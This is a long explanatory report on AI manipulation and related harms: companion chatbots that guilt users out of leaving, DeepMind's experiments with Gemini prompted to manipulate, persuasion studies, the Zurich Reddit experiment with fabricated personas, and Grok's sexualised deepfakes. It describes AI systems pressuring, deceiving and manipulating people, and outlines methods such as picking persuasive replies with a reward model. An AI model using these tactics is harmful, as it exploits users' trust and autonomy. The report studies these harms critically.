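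The study has other limits. Its abstract refers to "real farewells", but a language model wrote the user's side of every audited conversation. Each conversation was only a few messages long, so the audit can't show how an app treats someone who has used it for months. In the live experiments, people said goodbye because the program prompted them to. The participants were all adults, though De Freitas and colleagues think adolescents may be more susceptible. The figures for quitting are based on what people said about an imaginary app, so they don't measure actual quitting.

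Evidence of deliberate design is easier to find in an app's buttons and menus than in its conversations, because somebody has to program a pop-up, while a language model may produce a guilt-inducing goodbye that nobody wrote. Rauh and colleagues followed a fixed script through five companion apps, before and after paying for a subscription, and recorded "dark patterns", meaning interfaces that benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not the designer intends this. All five apps had them. HiWaifu, for example, shows a pop-up suggesting similar characters when a user closes a chat, and Linky has daily tasks and slot-machine games.

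### Character.AI's lawsuits, bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI has faced the most serious allegations of any companion company. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown that had much to do with his romantic and sexual relationship with one of the app's characters (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Several lawsuits accused the platform of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide. The company settled them early in 2026, without a ruling on whether its chatbots caused the harm. According to The News International (2026), US states and foreign regulators are also investigating the company.

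Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to a court notice reproduced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The filing came after the settlements, but that alone doesn't show that the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy.

The proposed sale raised a new problem because the company's assets include what people told their companions. State attorneys general said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belonged to minors. Forty-two attorneys general tried to block the sale. Earlier, 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for handling the data. In *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, Rijo (2026) found none of these conditions in the 48-page draft contract for bidders.

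Character.ai named the winning bidders in its auction on 2 December (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, bid more than $32 million for the app, its models and its brand. The News International puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. A court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

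Character.AI says the new owner will keep the app running and will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. That answers part of the states' objection, but the exclusion can protect only the minors whom the company has identified. The company may still transfer the conversations of a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult.

### A fine and a complaint over Replika

Italy's data protection authority, Garante privacy, fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, €5 million for data protection failures, not for discouraging users from leaving. It announced the fine in *AI*, a press release of May 2025. The authority had blocked Replika in February 2023. It found that at that time Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and had no way of checking ages although it claimed to exclude minors. Luka's later age checks still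 had several faults. An appeal was pending when the authority published the press release.

None of these findings concerns manipulation, so a company could fix every problem identified and still run a chatbot that begs users not to leave.

In January 2025, three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed a complaint with the FTC accusing Replika of deceptive marketing and of encouraging vulnerable users to become emotionally dependent on it. A complaint is a request for an investigation and does not establish wrongdoing. De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative goodbyes fit the FTC's description of dark patterns as practices that impair consumers' autonomy, and that they also fall under the EU's ban on manipulative techniques.

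### What California and New York require

California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), gives operators some duties towards everyone and others only towards users they know to be minors.

For all users, the operator must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It must also maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. For known minors, it must:

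- disclose that they are talking to an AI
- remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

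New York's law is simpler and has no separate rules for minors. An operator must have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to crisis services. It must also tell every user that the companion is not human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* identifies California's law as the first with protections specifically for minors, and notes that the right to sue could expose companies to large claims.

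California went further on 10 September 2026 with SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans, and obliges operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that an operator must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. This closes a gap in the first law, which protected minors only if the operator knew they were minors.

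### Does it help to know that the companion is a machine?

Critics of the disclosure rules object that people who feel guilty about leaving a chatbot usually know it is a chatbot. The farewell experiments support this objection, because the tactics worked on participants who had agreed to talk to an AI. In the experiments on flattering advice by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that a reply came from an AI also did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

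Timing is another weakness. The farewell tactics worked after five minutes, but a reminder every three hours would not appear in a 15-minute conversation. Under the 2025 California law, an adult who knowingly downloads an AI companion may never see a notice, because nothing has misled her about what it is.

The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that repeatedly reminding users they are talking to a chatbot could deepen the distress of those who are already isolated. Their opinion paper, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, is a reason for caution more than evidence of harm, and they call for research on how to word and time reminders.

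This objection can go too far, though. Everyone in the farewell experiments knew that Jessie was an AI, including those who got the neutral reply, so the experiments show that this knowledge doesn't prevent the effect, but not whether people who believed they were talking to a human would have stayed even longer. Disclosure also addresses a separate wrong, deceiving people about who is talking to them. A suggestion to take a break also gives a teenager a reason to stop that doesn't come from her companion.

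A notice that describes the tactic instead of the AI might work better. For example, an app could tell users that its characters may try to delay them when they say goodbye. According to the HBS AI Institute's summary, people who perceive manipulative intent behind a message respond to it with less curiosity. Nobody appears to have tested such a notice.

California's legislature considered addressing this pressure directly. An earlier draft of the 2025 law would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement, according to the legislature's analysis, and required reminders for all users, according to StateScoop. The final text contains neither provision. A companion app therefore doesn't violate that law merely by pleading with an adult not to leave, and the right to sue doesn't help that adult. The time limits in Adam's Law at least restrict how much longer such a message can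 keep a minor talking.

### The case for companions

Companions also help some people. De Freitas and other colleagues found earlier that talking to one can reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary (2026), in its analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, accepted that companions can provide support and comfort. A law that removed them would most hurt people with few alternatives.

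StateScoop also describes less favourable evidence from an MIT Media Lab study, in which people who used chatbots more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on them. Heavy use may be a cause of loneliness or a result of it. The two findings could both be right if short conversations relieve loneliness but hours of use replace human company. In that case, messages that prolong a conversation would reduce the benefit that defenders of companion apps want to protect.

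Taking a companion away can also hurt users, and some reported a reaction like grief when Replika removed erotic role-play. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots. He said in a message reproduced by the California Legislature that he wanted to protect children without a law that would "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". Rauh and colleagues cite a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once.

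These are strong arguments against a broad ban, but they don't justify manipulative goodbyes. Flourish offers companionship without them, and participants in the experiments didn't enjoy the conversation more when Jessie tried to keep them from leaving. A narrow rule could leave the apps available but prohibit them from obstructing people who want to stop. It would be hard to draft because "one more thing before you go" is ordinary speech as well as the most effective tactic in the study. Restraint tactics would be easier to define, as would the claim that a chatbot will suffer if the user leaves. The rule could reasonably require a company to justify that claim before its product repeats it to millions of people.

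## Experiments in which a model is told to manipulate people

Outsiders can't tell whether companion-app companies meant their chatbots to make leaving difficult, but researchers running an experiment write the model's instructions, so they know what it was told to do. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They told the model to manipulate some participants, gave it only a hidden goal with others, and compared the results.

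### How the nine studies worked

Each country had one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health. Participants rated a choice on a scale from 0 to 100 and then learned more about it in one of three ways, which the researchers assigned at random:

- They chatted with Gemini under a system prompt that gave it a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.
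- They chatted with Gemini under a prompt that gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive them or invent information.
- They turned over cards with one-sided information, without using AI.

The chats lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then rated the choice again and decided whether to act on their view, first by committing in principle and then by committing money. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum, between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small real bonus on their plan. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, such as a sleep aid that worked fast but left people groggy and a slower, gentler one. They could then ask for a health adviser and give up some of their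 bonus for a trial. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

To measure belief, the researchers counted how many of the people who initially leaned against the model's goal crossed the midpoint of the scale. Among people who were neutral or already leaned towards the goal, they counted how many moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

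### Large effects in finance and small ones in health

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. In finance, 316 of the 644 people who started out neutral or in agreement strengthened their belief after talking to the model that had instructions to manipulate. With the cards, 99 of 588 did. The odds are the number who did divided by the number who didn't, so the odds ratio is

(316 / 328) / (99 / 489) = 4.76.

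The share of people who strengthened their belief rose from 17% to 49%, so people were a little less than three times as likely to do so, not 4.76 times.

In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the model told to manipulate and the second is for the model given only a goal. A ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
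| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04* / 0.73 |
| Reversed belief | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79* |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20* / 1.16* | 1.07* / 1.05* |
| Commitment of money | 1.25* / 1.25* | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16* / 1.02* |

*Not significantly different from the cards.

The model beat the cards in 13 of the 24 comparisons, nearly all of them in policy and finance. In one health comparison it did significantly worse. Half of the people who talked to a model given only a goal strengthened their preference for a supplement, compared with 58% of those who read the cards.

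The cards probably explain much of this. In policy and finance they contained summarised opinions and analysts' views, but in health they were invented customer reviews, with lines such as "I was out cold in 15 minutes!" The goal-only prompt forbade the model to invent information, so it could not make up reviews of its own. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive in health than in the other two fields. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in safeguards on health topics made it stick more closely to its instructions.

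The choice of cards also affects the ranking of the three fields. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's summary of the research, reports that the AI was least effective on health, which is true relative to the cards. But the model told to manipulate strengthened the beliefs of 59% of the relevant participants in health, 56% in policy and 49% in finance, which is the opposite order. The finance ratio of 4.76 is so high partly because the finance cards persuaded hardly anyone.

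Results also differed by country. Indian results differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American results differed from each other in only five of 12. Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves or their money on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. However, these comparisons pooled all three conditions, and most of the policy questions differed between countries, so they show that people in different countries respond differently to one-sided material, but not that Gemini is better at manipulating people in one country than in another.

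### How often the model used manipulative cues

Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search the policy conversations for eight cues, to measure attempts at manipulation as well as its effects. The cues included fear, urgency, appeals to guilt, false promises, pressure to conform, and "othering", which means blaming or disparaging an outside group. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was prompted to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't.

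The second figure matters more for an ordinary business, because many sales prompts contain only a hidden goal. If cues were spread randomly across replies, a rate of 8.8% would mean that more than a third of five-reply conversations had at least one. The true share is probably lower, because cues will be concentrated in some conversations. Cue rates were higher in artificial conversations, where a second model played the participant. The model with only a goal had a rate of 22.3%, but this fell to 1.9% when the prompt told the model to help the person decide. This suggests that the goal itself causes most of the manipulation that the prompt didn't ask for.

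All these rates are approximate. The automated judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult cases, the judge and human experts agreed only slightly more often than chance. Lay raters and experts agreed even less, so the difficulty lies partly in the concept itself.

More cues did not reliably produce more persuasion. In the policy studies, the rate of cues more than tripled when the model was told to manipulate people, but none of the four outcomes differed detectably. Across all three fields, the instruction made a significant difference in three of 12 comparisons: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both measures of belief in health. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while othering and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with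 more change. Fear and guilt may have put people off, or the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. The researchers did not vary the cues separately, so they can't distinguish these explanations.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

If manipulative cues add so little, something else must have been persuading people. The best evidence of what that was comes from research on persuasion in general. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The table shows how much each of several changes added to the average shift in opinion, on a 100-point scale.

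| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Picking each reply with a reward model for persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

The second method resembles the training on thumbs-up ratings that made ChatGPT flatter people, but its reward model predicts how far a reply would change someone's opinion. The researchers trained this model on 56,283 conversations. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. Anyone with modest resources could use this method on a small open model. It raised the effect of one such model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of the much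 larger GPT-4o.

Telling the model to use facts raised its effect by 27%, from 8.34 to 10.60 points. This instruction worked better than every other strategy the researchers tried, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. Strategies that led a model to make more checkable claims generally made it more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim.

The claims also became less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figure fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Models apparently run short of true claims when they have to produce many quickly. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made slightly more false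 claims but was no more persuasive.

### Debaters, donations and petitions

Two experiments in 2026 went further by comparing models with skilled people and measuring real actions. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Letting the debaters practise against the AI and study what it would have written did not significantly improve their results.

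When the researchers slowed the AI to a human pace and limited its messages to about 50 words, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could barely tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

Whether this counts as manipulation is debatable. The AI relied on factual claims, as rational persuasion does, and some participants no doubt learned something. But few people can weigh 37 claims in 14 minutes. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues such as appeals to fear or guilt, so a message with ten dubious statistics and no such appeals could pass their test.

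In another experiment, the AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the fundraisers' company had worked for. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used real petitions, which people signed on a separate website with their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Telling the AI to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but raised signatures least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that combined several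 techniques, such as helping people plan what to do and asking for small commitments first, raised them by 23.7 points.

The AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the petition. A company that measured only changes of opinion would therefore miss much of its chatbot's effect on what people do. The Indian results in the DeepMind studies show a similar difference between effects on beliefs and effects on actions.

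### Short chats, paid volunteers and invented products

DeepMind's studies recorded people's views and choices immediately after the chat, so they don't show whether the changes lasted. Other experiments suggest that most of the effect fades. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. Five to ten months after the debate experiment, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A brief change of mind can still do harm if the person invests or signs something before the effect fades.

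All these researchers paid people to take part. DeepMind's participants had to exchange at least five messages with the model, whereas a customer can close the window after one. Products such as supplements were invented, so participants could not draw on their own or a friend's experience and had little to compare with what the model told them. In the policy studies, they could not leave the browser window to look anything up. For these reasons, the experiments may exaggerate how much a chatbot could influence people making the same decisions at home.

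These experiments may understate the risk of manipulation. A companion app can talk to the same person for months and learn what worries her. Ethical rules limited how aggressively the researchers could prompt the model with real participants, but a fraudster would ignore such rules. The studies also used only text and did not focus on vulnerable people.

The studies also lack a more basic comparison, with a version of Gemini set up only to help. Both the chatbot and the cards it was compared with were designed to influence participants. The studies therefore can't show how much of the effect came from manipulation rather than from having a conversation, which Hackenburg and colleagues found to be 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message by the same model. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the measured effects include honest persuasion. King overstates what the materials can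 do by describing them as a validated toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", and notes in the same paragraph that behaviour in a laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

### The University of Zurich's secret experiment on Reddit

One way to avoid an artificial setting is to test people who don't know they are in an experiment. Researchers at the University of Zurich did this on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the team posted AI-written replies from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. A researcher checked each reply for harmful content before it went up.

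Some of the replies claimed invented personal experience. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* lists replies written as a male rape victim who played down his trauma, a domestic violence counsellor, and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. Another AI read users' profiles so that the replies could appeal to them individually.

On this forum, people who post an opinion can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view. The Decoder reports that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the team's draft paper concluded the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. But someone who awarded a delta to an AI account posing as a rape victim may have been deferring more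 to the claimed experience than to the argument, so the number of deltas can't show how persuasive the AI would have been without the lies.

The researchers told the forum's moderators only afterwards. The moderators informed users and called the experiment unauthorised. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, described it as "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

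The team argued that asking for consent beforehand was impractical. This argument has some merit, because people who know that they may be arguing with an AI are likely to behave differently. The subject is also important, since a propagandist could do the same thing and would never disclose it. But the researchers could have asked the moderators for permission without alerting every user, and they could have hidden the use of AI without inventing a rape victim. People who visit a forum to have their views challenged have agreed to hear arguments, not to be research subjects or to confide in a fictitious person.

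Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study, although the principal investigator received a warning. The university later told 404 Media that it was investigating how the team conducted the research and that the results would not be published. Withholding the results denies the team any benefit from the deception, but it also makes the claim about persuasiveness difficult for others to check.

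DeepMind's researchers also deceived participants, telling some of them that they were testing a new investment or health platform. Ethics committees had reviewed both projects. But DeepMind's participants had signed up for a study, and all of them went through a debriefing with a compulsory quiz. Reddit's users had not agreed to take part, and they learned about the experiment from the forum's moderators. The researchers who used invented identities on Reddit wronged the people who read the comments, even when a comment earned no delta.

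### Why a deployer should measure both attempts and effects

A deployer can misjudge which of its prompts is more dangerous if it measures only manipulative cues or only effects on people. In DeepMind's policy studies, counting cues would have made the goal-only prompt look much safer than the manipulative one, yet it changed people's views about as much. A deployer that measured only effects would have seen little difference between the two and might have chosen the prompt that led the model to use fear, guilt or other manipulative cues in nearly a third of its replies.

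Counting how often a model tries to persuade people is much cheaper than measuring whether it succeeds, because it needs no human participants. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of whether models will try to persuade someone. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models tried almost every time on controversial topics and conspiracy theories. Such a test can show that a model is too willing to help a propagandist, but not whether the propaganda would work.

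Measuring effects requires people and a comparison group, and a company can easily repeat Zurich's mistake. An A/B test in which one version may be manipulative could harm customers who never agreed to it. It is safer to search existing conversations for manipulative cues and to test the effects on volunteers, comparing the model with a version instructed to help the person decide. The company should measure what the volunteers do as well as what they think, and check the accuracy of the model's claims separately, since neither of DeepMind's measures covers accuracy.

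A deploying organisation should also test the product in the field and country where people will use it. Gemini's results in finance would have been a poor guide to its results in health, and a bank in Mumbai can't assume that a test in London applies to its customers.

### DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation

DeepMind uses this research to help decide whether a new model is safe to release. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. In September 2025, the company added a level for harmful manipulation to its existing levels for dangers such as cyberattacks (Google DeepMind, 2025). A representative quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) said the company had developed new tests for manipulation, including some with human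 participants.

Under the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale as a result. The framework does not quantify "substantially", and it describes the level as exploratory.

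DeepMind also sets a lower alert threshold, meant to give warning before a model reaches the level. Gemini 3 Pro stayed below that threshold. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model was more effective than the non-AI comparison but not significantly more effective than earlier models.

The framework defines additional harm relative to a world without generative AI, which fits the experiments' use of cards as the comparison. But the result then depends on how persuasive the cards are, and the health studies show that a sufficiently persuasive set can make a model look harmless. The lack of a significant increase over earlier models is also limited reassurance, because several small increases could each go undetected and still add up.

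The framework also considers only outcomes, so the rates of 30.3% and 8.8% don't directly affect whether a model reaches the level. Akbulut and colleagues, however, argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. Considering only outcomes is defensible in a policy about severe, large-scale harm, but it means a business can't treat a model's clearance under the framework as evidence that the model won't manipulate its customers.

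If a model reached the level, DeepMind would have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it to the public. Safeguards might include further training, monitoring for misuse and action against users' accounts. In judging the remaining risk, DeepMind may consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, since its release would then add little danger. That is reasonable for any one release, but if every developer followed the same rule, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them.

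## Fake images and voices of real people

A deepfake can harm someone who has never used the system that made it, whereas the participants in DeepMind's manipulation studies had chosen to talk to the model. In late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began turning ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images and publishing them.

### A photo editor inside a social network

After xAI, which owns X, added picture editing to Grok, users could ask Grok's account to alter someone's photo on the network, and the account posted the new version publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that users flooded the account with requests to undress people in photos or put them in sexual poses. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. The account posted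 more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

Software that digitally undresses people in photographs was already available. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. But people had to seek out that forum, whereas X had the photo, the editing tool and the audience in one place. Some of the women targeted on X were celebrities, and others seem to have been ordinary users of the site.

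X first restricted the feature on 8 January (some reports say the 9th), when it limited the account's image-making to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, it stopped everyone from using the account to show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reports that the companies also blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal.

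Conger and colleagues found that after the new rule, the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The rule also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

In June 2026 Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some may have predated the restrictions, but the site was still hosting them, and guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had bought xAI by then, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market filing.

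### How many images there were

The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok's account produced between 29 December and 8 January, and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. CCDH classed 12,995 (65%) of the sampled images as sexualised, and 101 of these as probably showing children. Applied to all 4.6 million images, those rates give about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that probably show children.

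The figure of 23,000 sexualised images of children is an estimate based on the 101 that CCDH found in its sample, where each image represents about 231 in the full set. Sampling error gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The true number could fall outside that range if CCDH misjudged ages, which it could assess only by appearance. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which wrongly presents the estimate as a minimum. That wording also treats every sexualised image of a child as meeting the legal definition of abuse material, which CCDH's sample doesn't establish.

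The 3 million figure depends far more on CCDH's definition than on sampling error, which is negligible. CCDH counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as more explicit ones, and it did not assess whether the people shown had consented. Its total would include a picture of a woman in a swimsuit that she had requested herself.

Two other analyses used different definitions. Conger and colleagues had one AI model pick out images of women from 525,000 that Grok posted in the first week of January, and another judge which were sexual. They then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. So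 Grok almost certainly posted well over a million sexualised images in less than two weeks. It is unknown how many of them showed a real person who had not agreed to it.

### The investigations and a lawsuit

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It had not reached a decision by early December 2026. Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports X has produced under the act and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was part of X's service, or at least closely related to it. Investigators also opened a case under data protection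 law, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*.

Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). In February it concluded that the investigation could not extend to xAI (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The Online Safety Act clearly covers networks where people share content, but its coverage of chatbots is limited. Ofcom can therefore examine what Grok posted on X, but not what the same model produced on xAI's own website.

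Ofcom tested X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March. It found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes reach pornography on X, according to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). X fixed the fault, which had little to do with the reports about Grok. On 14 October Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case to concentrate on X's duties about illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. It had made no findings on those duties. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

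Users prompted Grok to make sexualised images of Jess Asato, a British MP, after she criticised Musk and the chatbot. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* that Asato sued xAI in June for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. In July she asked the High Court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. Her lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible. If the court agrees, a developer could be liable for an image that a user requested, and the gap in Ofcom's powers over xAI would matter less.

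### What the EU ban covers

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices. Intimate material means a realistic image, video or recording that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows that person in sexually explicit activity. Consent must be explicit, informed and specific to the material.

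The Act calls a company that puts a system on the market under its own name a "provider". That includes a business that sells an image app built for it by somebody else. The ban prohibits three things:

- A provider may not offer a system intended to make such material.
- A provider may not offer any other system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it, unless reasonable and adequate safeguards are in place.
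- A deployer may not use any system for the purpose of making it, including a lawful system whose safeguards the deployer has got round.

A deployer that produces such an image by accident does not break the rule. Someone who uses an app for purely personal reasons isn't a deployer under the Act, so a teenager who uses one to turn a classmate's photo into a fake nude has to be dealt with under criminal law.

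The ban does not cover realistic pictures of partly undressed people if their intimate parts are hidden and they are not engaged in sexually explicit activity. The rule would usually not protect a woman whom Grok depicted in a bikini without her consent, although privacy or data protection law might. Many of the 3 million images in CCDH's estimate were probably of this kind. The legislators kept the ban narrow partly to protect freedom of expression. They also left out cartoonish images, medical uses, and edits to an existing intimate picture that expose nothing more. The part of the ban on child sexual abuse material has its own definition, which does not depend on consent.

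A general image generator must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider must allow for foreseeable ways of bypassing them that need no significant technical modification, which would probably include the methods in openly circulating guides to bypassing Grok's restrictions. The provider must also respond when someone reports after release that a safeguard has failed.

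Breaches can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. National authorities share enforcement with the EU's AI Office, and the Commission has its own powers when a system is built into a very large platform, as Grok is on X. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading.

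That afternoon, researchers working for Green members of the European Parliament found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten together had more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. One day is too short to judge a ban, but the sites' operators and the authorities had known since July that it was coming. In June, one national regulator had told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not yet fully settled who would enforce what (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*).

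### The calls in President Biden's voice

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a voice like President Biden's urged them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for a rival Democratic candidate, had paid a New Orleans magician to make the recording with commercial voice-cloning software. The caller ID showed a number linked to a former chair of the state's Democratic party.

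The Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, fined Kramer $6 million for breaking the rules against falsifying caller ID. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million for vouching for the number without checking it properly. Neither penalty was for cloning a voice. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in June 2025.

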